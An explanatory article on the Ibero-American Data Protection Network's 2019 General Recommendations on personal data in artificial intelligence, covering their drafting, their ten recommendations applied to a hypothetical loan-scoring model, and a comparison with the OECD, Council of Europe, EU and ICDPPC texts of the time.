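# The Ibero-American Data Protection Network's 2019 General Recommendations on Personal Data in Artificial Intelligence

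## What are the Recommendations, and how were they drafted?

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network (RIPD, from its Spanish initials) brings together the public authorities that oversee the handling of personal information in Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra. On 21 June 2019, at a session in Naucalpan de Juárez, Mexico, its members approved the *General Recommendations for the Processing of Personal Data in Artificial Intelligence* (the Recommendations), a short text advising organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). It contains ten recommendations, which are not legally binding.

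The session was part of the 17th Ibero-American data protection meeting, which the network holds roughly once a year. There, the authorities also approved a longer companion guide, the RIPD's *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019), which applies each data protection principle and right to AI projects. Readers often confuse the two texts, which have the same date, place and author and cover mostly the same subject.

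Privacy regulators became involved in AI because systems that score loan applicants or sort job candidates use personal data. Most Ibero-American constitutions recognise the protection of that data as a fundamental right, according to the preamble to the RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017), the model rules for national laws on which both AI texts are based. Zamudio Salinas (2019), a speaker at the Mexican meeting, supported a broad view of that right in *Los datos personales y nuevas tecnologías* by quoting a ruling of Peru's Constitutional Tribunal. The ruling describes informational self-determination, a person's control over the use of information about them, as "relational", meaning that respecting it is often bound up with protecting other constitutional rights. On that reading, data protection regulators also have grounds to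 worry about discrimination.

### A network without powers of its own

The RIPD grew out of a meeting of representatives from 14 Ibero-American countries in La Antigua, Guatemala, from 1 to 6 June 2003. The region's heads of state and government backed the initiative that November in the final declaration of their summit in Santa Cruz de la Sierra, Bolivia. Trade mattered to the founders as well as rights. *Colombia and the Iberoamerican Data Protection Network (RIPD)*, a page by Colombia's data protection authority, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, lists growing commerce between Ibero-American citizens as one reason for the network.

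In the preamble to the 2017 Standards, the RIPD describes itself as a permanent forum for exchanging information, open to every country of the Ibero-American Community and to the public, private and social sectors. Its stated aim is to promote the legal developments needed for advanced data protection regulation. Such a forum can adopt and recommend texts, but it cannot legislate, order a company to change a system or impose a fine. Mexico's data protection authority at the time, the INAI, grouped the network with similar bodies in its *Informe de Labores 2019* (2019), whose table of contents lists the RIPD, the Asia-Pacific privacy forum and the worldwide conference of privacy commissioners among the "international networks" in which the institute took part.

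Only the individual members can investigate and penalise, each under its own national law. A company therefore breaks no rule merely by ignoring the Recommendations. The same conduct may still breach a national statute, which may be enforced by one of the authorities that approved the Recommendations. Lawyers use the term "soft law" for guidance like this, which authorities endorse but which is not binding by itself.

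The region was far from anything firmer when its authorities met in Cartagena de Indias, Colombia, in May 2019. Two delegates from Chile's transparency council, the CPLT, recorded the meeting in CPLT's *Reporte de Participación en Actividad Internacional*. The European Commission explained there that the European system obliges data protection authorities to cooperate. The Ibero-American authorities were still discussing whether to draft a text that might eventually become a treaty, and even that would have covered only mutual legal assistance after cross-border data breaches. Members that want a formal arrangement can make one in pairs. In AEPD's *Memorando de Entendimiento* (2020), the heads of the Spanish agency (the AEPD) and of the INAI each act on behalf of their own institution.

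### The terms

The 2017 Standards define five terms that are basic to the RIPD's guidance on AI. Remolina Angarita reproduces these definitions in the glossary of *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana* (2026).

*Personal data* means any information about an identified or identifiable natural person, in any form, including numbers, text, photographs and sound. A person is identifiable if someone can work out their identity, directly or indirectly, without disproportionate time or effort. A file may therefore still contain personal data after the names are removed. Because the definition depends on effort, what it covers can also change as tools improve, since a match that took weeks of work in 2017 may take minutes with better ones.

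The *controller* (in Spanish, *responsable*) is the person, company or public body that decides, alone or with others, the purposes, means and scope of the processing. The *processor* (*encargado*) is a service provider outside the controller's organisation that handles the data in the controller's name and on its behalf. The *data subject* (*titular*) is the natural person the data are about. *Processing* covers almost anything done with data, from collecting and storing to consulting, transferring and "in general" any use. Training a model on people's records and running the finished model on a new applicant both count as processing.

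Suppose a hospital hires a software firm to predict which patients will miss their appointments. The hospital is the controller because it decides why and how to use the records, the firm is a processor, and the patients are the data subjects. If the firm then keeps the records to improve a product it sells to others, it is deciding a purpose for itself, and on these definitions it looks like a controller for that use. This can easily happen in AI projects, because data collected for one client can be valuable for the next model. The RIPD restates the distinction in the companion guide, which says that a processor has no power to decide the scope or content of the processing and must keep to the controller's terms.

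### The 2017 Standards as common ground

A regional text on AI needs some law to refer to, and in 2017 the region had no single body of data protection law. The RIPD conceded in the preamble to the Standards that not all Ibero-American states had data protection legislation, and found that the existing laws differed in the concepts, principles, rights and procedures they recognised. Advice to "comply with data protection law when you use AI" therefore gives little guidance in a country without a statute, and its meaning varies between countries whose statutes differ.

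The network responded with the Standards, a common list of principles and rights that states without a data protection law could use as a starting point and states with an old law could use to modernise it. The authorities had tried something similar in 2007 with a set of harmonisation guidelines. They also drew on the standards that the international conference of privacy authorities had approved in Madrid in 2009, and on models from the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Asia-Pacific economic forum and the European Union. The EU's new data protection regulation was especially influential. In the preamble to the Standards, the RIPD calls the European framework an obligatory and decisive reference for national laws in the region.

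The Standards are worded a little unevenly on their legal force. The preamble opens in the name of "the Ibero-American States", as a treaty would, and according to one recital national laws *must* adopt the benchmarks in the Standards. But it was the network's members who approved the document, and the adopting clause describes it as guidelines for future legislation. The RIPD also presents the rules as flexible enough for states to adopt without contravening their domestic law. The adopting clause seems the better guide to what the members could do, because a data protection authority cannot normally commit its state, and nothing in the Standards takes effect until a legislature passes it.

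The Recommendations acquired some standing as a reference. According to the CPLT, the INAI told the Cartagena meeting in 2019 that the Organization of American States had based a proposed update of its own privacy principles on them. The legislative gaps closed slowly, though. DataGuidance's *International*, a news item on the 2019 activity report that the network published in May 2020, mentions bills still awaiting approval in countries including El Salvador, Ecuador and the Dominican Republic.

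### Two texts from one session

In the introduction to the companion guide, the RIPD describes the Standards as the normative instrument and common reference for all members, and the Recommendations as the general text on AI. The companion guide offers more detailed guidelines that are "complementary" to the Recommendations.

The companion guide follows the Standards article by article. Each chapter on a principle restates the relevant article, such as Article 17 on purpose or Article 21 on security, and then lists what an AI project should do about it. Later chapters cover processors, the rights of data subjects and preventive measures in the same way. The Recommendations instead give ten broad pieces of advice to whoever develops or uses an AI system.

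The two texts are also easy to confuse because the companion guide covers ten principles, so "the RIPD's ten points on AI" could describe either text, although the lists do not match. The title of the Recommendations also varies. The introduction to the companion guide gives it once with the word "general" and once without, which could suggest a third document. The RIPD's revised Standards, *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026), use a slightly different version, without "personal". They list the Recommendations and the companion guide as two separate texts, both approved in Naucalpan de Juárez on 21 June 2019, which confirms that there is no third document.

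### From mandate to approval

The RIPD published an itinerary for the 2017 Standards that shows who drafted them and who had a chance to object. In June 2016, at a meeting in Santa Marta, Colombia, the members assigned the drafting to the INAI. The INAI presented a preliminary draft in Montevideo that November, and members had December to comment. In May 2017, participants at a workshop in Cartagena reviewed the resulting text with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the Organization of American States and, by video link, the European Commission. The members approved the text unanimously in a closed session in Santiago de Chile in June 2017 and proclaimed it in an open one.

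The origins of the AI texts are less well documented, starting with the mandate. In the companion guide, the RIPD traces the subject to the worldwide conference of privacy commissioners, which took up AI and robotics in Marrakech in 2016 and adopted a declaration on AI in Brussels in 2018. This explains the RIPD's interest, but the conference did not instruct it to write anything on either occasion. The nearest thing to a mandate is "RIPD 2020", the strategy that the network agreed in Montevideo in November 2016. One of its aims was to draw up guidelines that could serve as parameters for future regulation in the region. That aim is general, and the network had the Standards in mind when citing it. It is not known whether, or when, the members specifically decided to commission a text on AI.

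A draft of some kind existed by the spring of 2019. The authorities met in Cartagena from 15 to 17 May to settle common criteria on several subjects, including AI. According to the CPLT delegates, Colombia's Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio presented a "proposal for a guide" on personal data and AI on the first day. The guide was meant to explain the main legal issues and offer recommendations to developers of AI products, so that they would take data protection rules into account from the design stage. In their final declaration, the authorities did not approve an AI text but agreed to keep discussing documents on the network's rules of procedure, cloud computing and AI. The delegates' summary of the declaration does not make clear whether the authorities were considering one AI text or two.

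The Colombian proposal sounds much like the Recommendations in both audience and purpose. The Australian National University's repository also took its copy of the RIPD's English version from the Colombian authority's website, and the catalogue entry has the subject tag "Colombia". A reasonable guess is that the Recommendations began as a Colombian draft, perhaps under Nelson Remolina Angarita, who headed data protection at the Superintendencia at the time. But this evidence is circumstantial, since the authority may have hosted the translation simply to spread it, and others could have taken over the May proposal before June.

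The companion guide may have been drafted in Mexico, though the evidence for this is weaker and doesn't identify an author. Mexico's INAI had drafted the Standards that the guide follows closely. Like Mexico's 2010 law for the private sector, the guide also accepts "tacit" consent, which a person gives by not objecting after reading a privacy notice.

There is better evidence for the public consultation, at least for the companion guide. In a note at the front of the guide, the RIPD states that it put "this document" out to public consultation and considered the comments when it wrote the final version. The itinerary of the 2017 Standards lists comments from members and a workshop with outside institutions, but no public consultation. The note in the guide does not give the dates of the consultation, the number or names of those who replied, or any change that followed. The Recommendations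 may well have gone through the same process, since the members approved both texts at one session, but the note refers only to the guide.

The timing raises a further doubt, because only five weeks separate the end of the Cartagena meeting from the vote in Naucalpan. If the RIPD opened its consultation after Cartagena, the public had a few weeks at most to comment, and the drafters had very little time to respond. If the consultation came earlier, people were commenting on a text whose content the authorities had not yet settled.

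The comments do not appear to be public. That spring, several Latin American digital rights groups argued in ADC's *Ética y protección de datos en la inteligencia artificial* (2019) that the debate on AI should include the perspectives of the Global South, and of Latin America and the Caribbean in particular. But they were responding to a separate consultation on AI by the worldwide conference of privacy commissioners, so their paper is not evidence of what anyone told the RIPD.

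Little is known about the final approval beyond its date. The slides that Zamudio Salinas prepared for her panel date the meeting to 19 and 20 June, ending the day before the vote, so the members probably approved the texts in a separate session after the panels, much as they had approved the Standards behind closed doors in 2017. It is not known whether anyone dissented. The approval did not stand out in accounts of the network's year either. DataGuidance's summary of the 2019 activity report highlights a new permanent working group of authorities, legislative news from member states and the permanent secretary's travels, but does not mention AI.

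## What do the ten recommendations ask of an organisation that uses AI?

The legal news site JD Supra lists the headings of the Recommendations, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. Comply with local law on personal data.
2. Make an impact assessment.
3. Build in privacy, ethics and security by design and by default.
4. Put accountability into practice.
5. Set up suitable governance in organisations that develop AI products.
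6. Take measures to secure the data protection principles.
7. Respect data subjects' rights and give people effective ways to use them.
8. Ensure the quality of the data.
9. Use anonymisation tools.
10. Increase trust and transparency.

Apart from mentioning AI products in the fifth heading, the list would suit any business that handles personal data. AI changes how an organisation carries out these duties, and the companion guide gives detailed instructions for doing so. For example, a hypothetical lender wants to score loan applicants with a model that learns from past borrowers' records which kinds of applicant repay.

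### Before the project starts

Recommendation 1 is to comply with local law. In its companion guide, the RIPD advises controllers to check the rules of their own sector, such as health, finance or banking, as well as the data protection statute. It also suggests looking at case law and human rights guidance. Controllers also need a legal basis for each use of data. The 2017 Standards recognise nine, including consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal duty, and the controller's legitimate interests where the person's rights do not outweigh them. It would be sensible to keep a written note of the basis for each use as evidence. The RIPD also advises controllers to put the duty to comply with the law into their contracts with outside firms.

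The impact assessment (recommendation 2) should come before any design work. Colombia's authority, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, says that both it and the RIPD give this advice in its *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2021), which describes a scheme for advising companies on AI projects at the design stage. The authority also says there that it led and contributed to the drafting of AI texts including the Recommendations, so its account carries some weight, although it adapts the advice to online commerce.

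According to the Superintendencia, an assessment should contain at least a detailed description of the planned processing, an evaluation of the specific risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms, and the measures for dealing with those risks. Mejía, a manager at EY Law, lists the same three parts in his account of recommendation 2 in *¿Cómo convertir un riesgo en beneficio?*. He mixes the RIPD's advice with Peruvian law and his own opinions, but the match suggests that the three parts come from the Recommendations themselves.

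The lender would describe which records it plans to use, where they came from, what the score predicts and who will see it. Its list of risks might include leaked files, refusals based on wrong data, and lower scores for a neighbourhood where most residents belong to one ethnic group. The lender would name a measure against each risk and someone responsible for that measure.

Under Article 41 of the 2017 Standards, a controller must make an assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put data protection rights at high risk. In its companion guide, the RIPD tells AI developers to make one whenever a project uses personal data, uses a kind of AI that people could perceive as particularly intrusive, or produces results that could lead to decisions affecting them. The first condition covers nearly every project within the guide's scope, so the other two are almost redundant. A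 small firm sorting customer emails would need an assessment, just as the lender would.

The guide also requires the assessment to examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. This is probably the hardest part for the lender, which has to explain why it needs a learned model if its existing method works tolerably well. Training a model on borrowers' records already counts as processing, so a lender that builds a prototype with real files and does its assessment just before launch has done it too late.

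The RIPD tells controllers to document the assessment so they can show it to the authority during an inspection or a dispute, and to check periodically whether the measures are working. Under the recommendations, national law determines which projects must have an assessment and when the controller must submit the result.

### Old data and new purposes

Recommendation 6 covers the data protection principles in general. Of these, the purpose principle causes the most trouble for AI. The lender's past borrowers gave their records to get and repay a loan. Under Article 17 of the 2017 Standards, the lender cannot use those records for another purpose unless one of the nine legal bases supports the new use.

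The RIPD advises controllers to identify their purposes as early as possible, to name the use of AI explicitly among them, and to explain them in ordinary language. A controller should tell data subjects about a new purpose that is compatible with the original one, and get fresh consent for one that is neither compatible nor analogous. A controller that receives data from another organisation should check that that organisation told people about the AI use, so the lender should check this before training a model on customer records bought from a retailer.

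These instructions work well for uses that the controller can foresee. A borrower who took out a loan in 2015 could hardly have agreed to a model that nobody had thought of building. Naming "AI" as a purpose in new contracts does not help much either, because the RIPD advises that consent should cover specific purposes, not processing in general. In the same guide, it acknowledges that developers find it hard to know in advance exactly what information an algorithm will need. It recommends continuing to check whether each item is still necessary. This limits how much data the lender holds but gives the borrower no new choice.

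The word "compatible" is also open to argument. The lender might say that scoring new applicants is much like assessing the old ones. A past borrower might answer that the lender is now using her file to help decide whether strangers get loans, which has nothing to do with her own loan. The lender makes the first judgement, and it has an interest in the answer.

Even when the lender asks for consent, a borrower's silence may be enough, because the guide allows tacit consent where national law does. The lender may also avoid asking for consent by relying on legitimate interests. Consent is therefore a weak safeguard against unforeseen uses. A written explanation of why the new purpose is compatible would probably protect borrowers better, because an authority can read it and disagree. The RIPD does ask controllers to keep records of consent and a list of people who refused purposes that aren't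 necessary for their relationship with the controller.

The RIPD recommends stricter treatment for sensitive data, such as health records. It advises organisations to use such data in automated decisions only with the data subject's consent or under an exception in local law.

### Building the system

Under recommendation 3, the lender has to address privacy while the design is still easy to change. Mejía explains privacy by design as making privacy an essential part of the software's architecture, so that protection is in place before any risk materialises. Privacy by default means that the system's standard settings collect and store only the data necessary for its purpose. A loan app that automatically reads an applicant's phone contacts does not provide privacy by default, even if she can turn that setting off.

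In the companion guide, the RIPD adds that the default settings should limit how many people can see the data. It advises developers to look for a less invasive way to reach the same goal, to use, where possible, AI that needs no personal data, and to consider synthetic data, which are artificial records. The lender could compare a model that uses only income and repayment history with one that also uses shopping habits. If adding the shopping data barely improves accuracy, their use is hard to justify. The lender should keep the results of the comparison on file.

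The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio applies the same approach to ethics and security. It says only in general terms that ethics should be part of the design and use of data in AI projects. It is more concrete about security measures, which should prevent people from accessing data without authorisation or from altering, destroying, misusing or passing them on. The strength of these measures should depend on factors such as the sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected.

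Anonymisation (recommendation 9) starts with deciding whether the project needs to identify anyone. Mejía points out that the impact assessment may show that it doesn't. He also distinguishes two procedures in Peruvian law, irreversible anonymisation and reversible "dissociation", and considers both suitable for protecting privacy. But if the lender replaces names with codes and keeps the key, it can still identify its borrowers, so under the 2017 definition it still holds personal data and all the other duties still apply. The lender could perhaps train its model on anonymised records, but it must know who an applicant is when it decides on her loan.

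For data quality (recommendation 8), Mejía lists five steps, all of which leave a written record. The controller should record where the data came from, audit the data behind the algorithm's decisions, give the training data "veracity scores", update them periodically, and keep separate data sets for validating the decision process. The last step is standard practice in machine learning, because a model can do well on the data it learned from and badly on new data.

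Mejía presents accurate data as a way to reduce machine bias, but accuracy is not enough. The data scientist Juan Sebastián Moreno Pabón gave an example from policing at a January 2020 event where Remolina Angarita was also on the programme (Remolina Angarita, 2022, *Tratamiento de datos personales e inteligencia artificial*). Arrests for drug use do not match the pattern of use reported in surveys. Every arrest record may be correct, but a model trained on them will still reflect where the police went rather than where people used drugs. If the police then use the model to decide where to patrol, they make more arrests in those places, and the new records reinforce the old pattern.

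Moreno Pabón's slides include a theoretical correction that gives less weight to crimes recorded in heavily patrolled places. If the police go to a neighbourhood with 90% probability, the model should learn from only 10% of the crimes they observe there. The lender has a similar problem that is harder to correct. It finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so if the first model wrongly refuses a group, the lender gets no evidence of the mistake.

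This makes the guide's advice on bias particularly useful. The RIPD tells controllers to monitor the model constantly for bias and to produce reports and statistics that they can analyse. It also advises against models that emphasise traits such as ethnic origin, religion, health, gender, disability or economic condition if this leads to arbitrary discrimination. Including economic condition is awkward for a lender, which has to judge whether people can afford to repay. The qualification about arbitrary discrimination is therefore important, and the lender would need to show that each financial variable helps to predict repayment.

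### Proof and responsibility

Demonstrated accountability (recommendation 4) concerns what the lender can prove. In his slides for the January 2020 event, Remolina Angarita explained that compliance measures must be appropriate, effective, useful, timely and demonstrable, and that the organisation must keep reviewing them. He took this from Colombian law, but it shows how one of the network's main regulators understood the term. The lender would fall short of this standard if nobody followed its policy, or if it had a good safeguard but no record of it.

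Remolina Angarita also presented a cycle for managing risks, in which an organisation identifies, measures, controls and monitors each one. Suppose the lender identifies a risk that its model is refusing too many self-employed people who would have repaid. It can measure the problem by having staff review a sample of refusals and approving some borderline applicants to see whether they repay. It can control the risk by sending such cases to an employee, and monitor it by repeating the review every few months. Its records of these steps serve as proof that it managed the risk.

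The companion guide restates the general mechanisms in Article 20 of the 2017 Standards, which include a budget for data protection, binding internal policies, staff training, audits and a complaints procedure. For AI, the RIPD adds that controllers should keep the documents that support their selection of data, along with evidence of how they developed the algorithm and whether they tested it properly before use. This is probably the most practical instruction in the guide, because without these records nobody could work out two years later why the lender's model used a particular variable.

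Under recommendation 5, on governance, organisations should define the responsibilities of everyone involved in designing, developing, deploying and using the technology, and document the compromises they make. The lender might decide, for example, to delete old records on time even though the model would be slightly more accurate with them. The recommendation's heading refers only to organisations that develop AI products, but the guide's wording also covers those that use them.

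If the lender buys its model from a software firm, the contract becomes important evidence. The RIPD acknowledges that controllers and processors are hard to tell apart in AI development, so it advises giving the processor specific written instructions on how it may use the data and for what purposes. A footnote in the guide adds that an outside firm becomes a controller itself if it has enough freedom and expertise to decide which data to obtain and how to apply its own analytical techniques. Many AI suppliers would fit that description. The lender still has to supervise its suppliers constantly and should secure the right to inspect their work, so blaming the vendor's system is a weak response to a complaint.

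### What applicants should know

The ten headings include transparency (recommendation 10) but not explainability, which is the ability to give people an understandable account of how a system reaches its results. The companion guide covers both. The RIPD advises controllers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system or when one will process their data. It also advises controllers not to deceive people about whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, so the lender should not present its online assistant as a human loan officer.

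Controllers also have to describe the system's logic in clear and simple language, including at least the basics of how it works and how it weights and correlates the data. They do not have to explain the algorithm completely or disclose it. The RIPD suggests videos, cartoons and standard icons for complicated information. It also says the explanation should avoid affecting the user's experience, which could give a company an excuse to keep the explanation short.

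A data subject can get somewhat more information under the right of access. The guide advises controllers to explain, where possible, the algorithm's variables and their weight, the type of input data and the expected output. Controllers should also consider letting people check their own profile and its sources. Keeping a dated copy of each notice would let the lender prove what an applicant knew when she applied.

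### When the lender refuses an applicant

Human oversight does not appear in the headings either, but it comes under data subjects' rights (recommendation 7). Mejía says people should take part in decisions so that the AI does not make them alone. He also says that after an automated decision, the controller should tell the person what it decided and let her give her view and challenge the result. He does not mention telling her the reasons, and Article 29 of the 2017 Standards gives her a stronger basis for requesting them.

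Article 29 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based only on automated processing. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person significantly, and the processing must evaluate personal aspects without human intervention, or analyse or predict things like economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. A fully automatic loan refusal fits easily. Article 29 has three exceptions:

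- The processing is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract between the data subject and the controller.
- National law authorises it.
- The data subject has given consent that the controller can demonstrate.

A person whose case falls under the contract or consent exception still has the right to human intervention, to an explanation of the decision, to express her point of view and to contest the result. Article 29 does not extend these safeguards to decisions that national law authorises. In its companion guide, the RIPD partly fills this gap by advising controllers to guarantee the right to contest a decision wherever the right to avoid automation does not apply, and to recognise a right to human intervention whenever they use automated processing.

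Article 29 also prohibits automated processing that has the effect of discriminating on grounds including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, union membership, health, and genetic or biometric data. None of the exceptions applies to this ban. The list does not name gender or disability, but the guide mentions both in its separate advice on discrimination.

The lender will probably rely on the contract exception. It may struggle to show that automation is *necessary*, and not just convenient because of its speed and low cost, since banks decided on loans by hand long before they used machine-learning models. Asking for consent avoids that argument, but applicants don't have much of a choice if the lender turns them away for saying no.

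Suppose the lender refuses an applicant, and she asks for the logic behind the decision. If the lender uses a simple points system, a basic account is enough. For example, everyone might start with 60 points, gain 2 for each year in their current job, lose 15 for each missed payment, and need 50 to be accepted. With one year in her job and one missed payment, she scores 47. If the missed payment is a mistake in her file, she can work out that her score should be 62, use her right to rectification and ask the lender to decide again.

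A learned model may not have fixed weights like these. A missed payment might lower the score by 5 points for 80% of applicants and by 30 for the other 20%, who have also moved house recently. The average reduction is 10 points, and the lender could truthfully report that as the variable's weight. But if an applicant has just moved, the missed payment lowered her score by 30 points, and she can't use the reported average to work out what went wrong or to contest her result.

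A description of basic logic therefore helps people find wrong facts or object to a variable the lender should not use, but it does not usually help them show that the model gave too much weight to a correct fact. For that, the applicant needs the reasons for her own score, and preferably what would have changed the outcome. The right to an explanation "of the decision taken" under Article 29 supports a request for this, but neither the article nor the companion guide specifies what the explanation must contain. If she suspects discrimination, she would also need to know how the model treated other people, which only the lender's monitoring reports are likely to show. She has no obvious way to get these reports herself, though an authority could ask for them.

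The employee who reviews her case needs the same information. An employee who sees only a score of 47 and a recommendation to refuse can do little except agree. Article 29 sets no standard for how thorough the review must be, but a lender that took the right seriously would give the reviewer the full file and the power to overturn the refusal. It would also record the applicant's arguments, the reviewer's reasons and the outcome. Frequent reversals would be a sign that something is wrong with the model.

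Mejía thinks this recommendation could become an obstacle to AI projects, and he wants regulators to seek a better balance with innovation. The burden seems manageable for the lender, because the exceptions allow it to automate the first decision and its staff would review only contested refusals. Its costs would rise if many people complained, but then the reviews would probably be worth paying for.

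## How do they compare with the OECD and European texts of the time?

Four international texts on AI came out in the eight months before the RIPD's vote in Naucalpan. None is binding, and the RIPD's drafters probably used all four in some form.

The earliest text is the *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence*, which the worldwide conference of privacy commissioners (ICDPPC) adopted in Brussels in October 2018. The French and Italian authorities wrote it with the European Data Protection Supervisor. Argentina and Mexico were the only RIPD members among its 14 co-sponsors. Its six principles cover fairness, accountability, transparency, responsible design, individual rights and bias.

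The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, published guidelines on AI and data protection in January 2019. They came from the committee for Convention 108, the organisation's data protection treaty, which Uruguay, Mexico and Argentina have also joined. One part of the guidelines is for developers, manufacturers and service providers, and another is for legislators and policymakers.

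In April 2019, independent experts appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019. It has five principles for the organisations and people who build or run AI systems, and five policies for governments. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru signed up, although none was a member at the time. According to the *Guía para entidades públicas y privadas en materia de Transparencia*, published by Argentina's data protection authority (AAIP), the OECD revised the text in May 2024, and the changes included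 new wording on disinformation and on overriding systems that behave in unwanted ways.

### What the drafters used

The RIPD's companion guide names two of these texts. Its introduction mentions the 2018 declaration, and a footnote cites advice from the Council of Europe's guidelines that developers should cut unnecessary data during training and then monitor the model's accuracy.

The guide also borrows from other texts without citing them. Its advice to let people contest an automated decision when they have no right to avoid automation closely follows the declaration's fifth principle. One passage on security lists five of the seven EU requirements in their original order: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, and accountability. Its account of explainability follows the EU guidelines almost phrase by phrase.

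The European experts' draft of December 2018 had ten requirements with different names from the seven in the final text of April 2019, so the RIPD probably added these passages between April and June 2019. The RIPD left out two of the seven. Its guide covers discrimination at length elsewhere but has nothing on the environment.

The Recommendations' reference list appears to include the 2018 declaration, the EU guidelines, the OECD Recommendation, Canada's directive on automated decisions and a Council of Europe report on AI and data protection. In *El tratamiento de datos en entornos digitales*, Mantelero names both that report and the January 2019 guidelines among his work as the Council's scientific expert, so his ideas could have reached the drafters through either document.

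This list may not belong to the Recommendations, but one of its entries, a Colombian study of automated investment advice, is some evidence that it does. *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data* (Brian Nougrères, 2023), a report by the UN's expert on privacy, reproduces a diagram of algorithmic risks from the Recommendations and quotes the Colombian study to explain it. If the list does belong to the Recommendations, the drafters were still adding references in late May, a few weeks before the vote.

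### The texts side by side

The table lists the Recommendations and the companion guide separately where they differ. "Legal basis" means the law or authority each text relies on.

| | RIPD texts | ICDPPC declaration | Council of Europe guidelines | EU guidelines | OECD Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Recommendations: AI developers. Guide: controllers, developers and suppliers | Everyone who creates, develops or uses AI | Developers and suppliers; lawmakers | Everyone who builds, uses or is affected by AI | Organisations and people active in AI; governments |
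| Legal basis | National data protection law and the 2017 Standards | Human rights and data protection principles | Convention 108 | EU fundamental rights and ethical principles | Commitment by governments, without binding force |
| What is regulated | Personal data in AI | AI systems, mainly through data and rights | Personal data in AI | AI systems | AI systems |
| Impact assessment | Recommendation 2; the guide covers almost any project with personal data | Effects on individuals and society | Effects on human rights | Effects on fundamental rights, plus a checklist | Continuous risk management |
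| Explanation | Guide: basic logic; variables and weights where possible | Purpose and effects of the system | Reasoning and its consequences | Suited to the person affected | Factors and logic behind an outcome |
| Human oversight | Guide: right to human intervention | Overall human control | Freedom to depart from the system's advice | Several levels of control | Safeguards that preserve human choice |
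| Redress | Guide: right to contest, complaints procedure | Right to object or challenge | Right to object | Accessible redress | Ability to challenge an outcome |
| Technical robustness | Recommendations: security and data quality. Guide: also reliability and resistance to attack | Accurate, current data | Monitoring of accuracy | A full requirement, including fallback plans | A full principle, covering foreseeable misuse |
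| Duties of governments | Guide: public bodies must stay within their legal powers | Call for common international rules | Transparency in procurement; consultation of regulators | No separate set | Five policies, including research and job training |

The texts' approaches to impact assessment differ mainly in which people they cover. The ICDPPC's members wanted developers to assess the expected effects on individuals and society when a project starts and throughout its life cycle. The companion guide has a similar sentence, but it refers only to "risks" and to the life cycle of the *data*. Its chapter on impact assessments concentrates on risks to data subjects. A lender could complete that assessment without considering how its model affects people who never apply for a loan, such as residents of a neighbourhood where the lender has stopped advertising.

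Explaining AI decisions was already a contentious subject when the Network drafted its recommendations. The ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019) summarises 17 responses to a public consultation on the declaration, eight of them from businesses or their associations. CIPL, an information policy think tank, considered it practically impossible to explain why certain complex algorithms reach a particular result, and suggested human review and redress as alternatives. Google argued that publishing source code would help only experts and could expose systems to misuse.

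The RIPD took a middle position. Its companion guide calls for disclosure of variables and weights where possible, but not of the algorithm itself. The OECD Recommendation is less specific about what to disclose, but it states the purpose more clearly, which is that people harmed by a system should understand enough about the factors and logic to challenge the outcome. An explanation that met this standard would probably help a refused loan applicant more than a list of average weights.

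The texts also share an ambiguity about human oversight. The European Banking Federation pointed out in its response that the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision could mean a ban on such decisions or only a right to request a human one. The RIPD has the same problem, because Article 29 of its 2017 Standards uses the same wording. Under a ban, a lender would need one of the exceptions before automating its decisions, whereas a right to request would let it automate every refusal and have a person decide only when an applicant asks. Few applicants may ask. A Danish respondent, who called the problem "technological fatalism", said that nobody ever challenges decisions once an AI-assisted system is in place.

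The RIPD dropped a form of redress that its models included, the right to object to technologies that influence people's opinions or personal development. This right appears in the declaration and, according to Mondaq's *Council Of Europe Releases Guidelines On Artificial Intelligence And Data Protection*, in the Council of Europe's guidelines. The companion guide recognises an objection based on a person's particular situation, or one to direct marketing and related profiling, so it gives people a less obvious basis for objecting to a news feed that selects political stories for them.

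The RIPD texts most closely resemble the EU guidelines in their treatment of technical robustness. The companion guide covers attacks, reliability and unexpected harm, and Brian Nougrères's account shows that the Recommendations deal with faulty data, programming errors and imprecise outputs. The EU guidelines go further by requiring a fallback plan for system failures, such as switching to simpler rules or handing the case to a person.

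### Harm without personal data

Broadly, the RIPD's recommendations explain existing legal duties, while the OECD and EU texts also cover harm that involves no personal data. The EU experts wanted AI to be "lawful, ethical and robust", but they concentrated on ethics and robustness and assumed that organisations would obey the law. PANELFIT (2022), a European research project, later wrote guidelines to find the overlap between the experts' ethical recommendations and EU data protection law, which suggests that readers could not treat one as a version of the other.

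The companion guide goes further beyond data protection than the Recommendations do. In it, the RIPD advises organisations not to let AI increase structural inequalities or harm groups of people, and to consider AI's effect on society. A regulator would struggle to derive all of this from a statute about personal data. The borrowed passages on robustness also concern the whole AI system, but they appear under principles for processing personal data, so it is unclear whether they apply to a project that uses no personal data.

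Many AI projects use no personal data. Mejía says that AI development does not necessarily involve it, and Cippitani, in *Retos jurídicos del tratamiento de los datos (personales y no personales)*, describes AI as running on both personal and non-personal data. For example, a city could decide where to cut bus services with a model that uses only passenger totals for each stop. If the totals were low in a poor district because the buses there were unreliable, the model could recommend cutting them further. Nobody in the district would be a data subject, so nobody could ask for access, rectification or human intervention under the 2017 Standards. But the OECD principles and the EU guidelines would both apply to the system, at least as advice.

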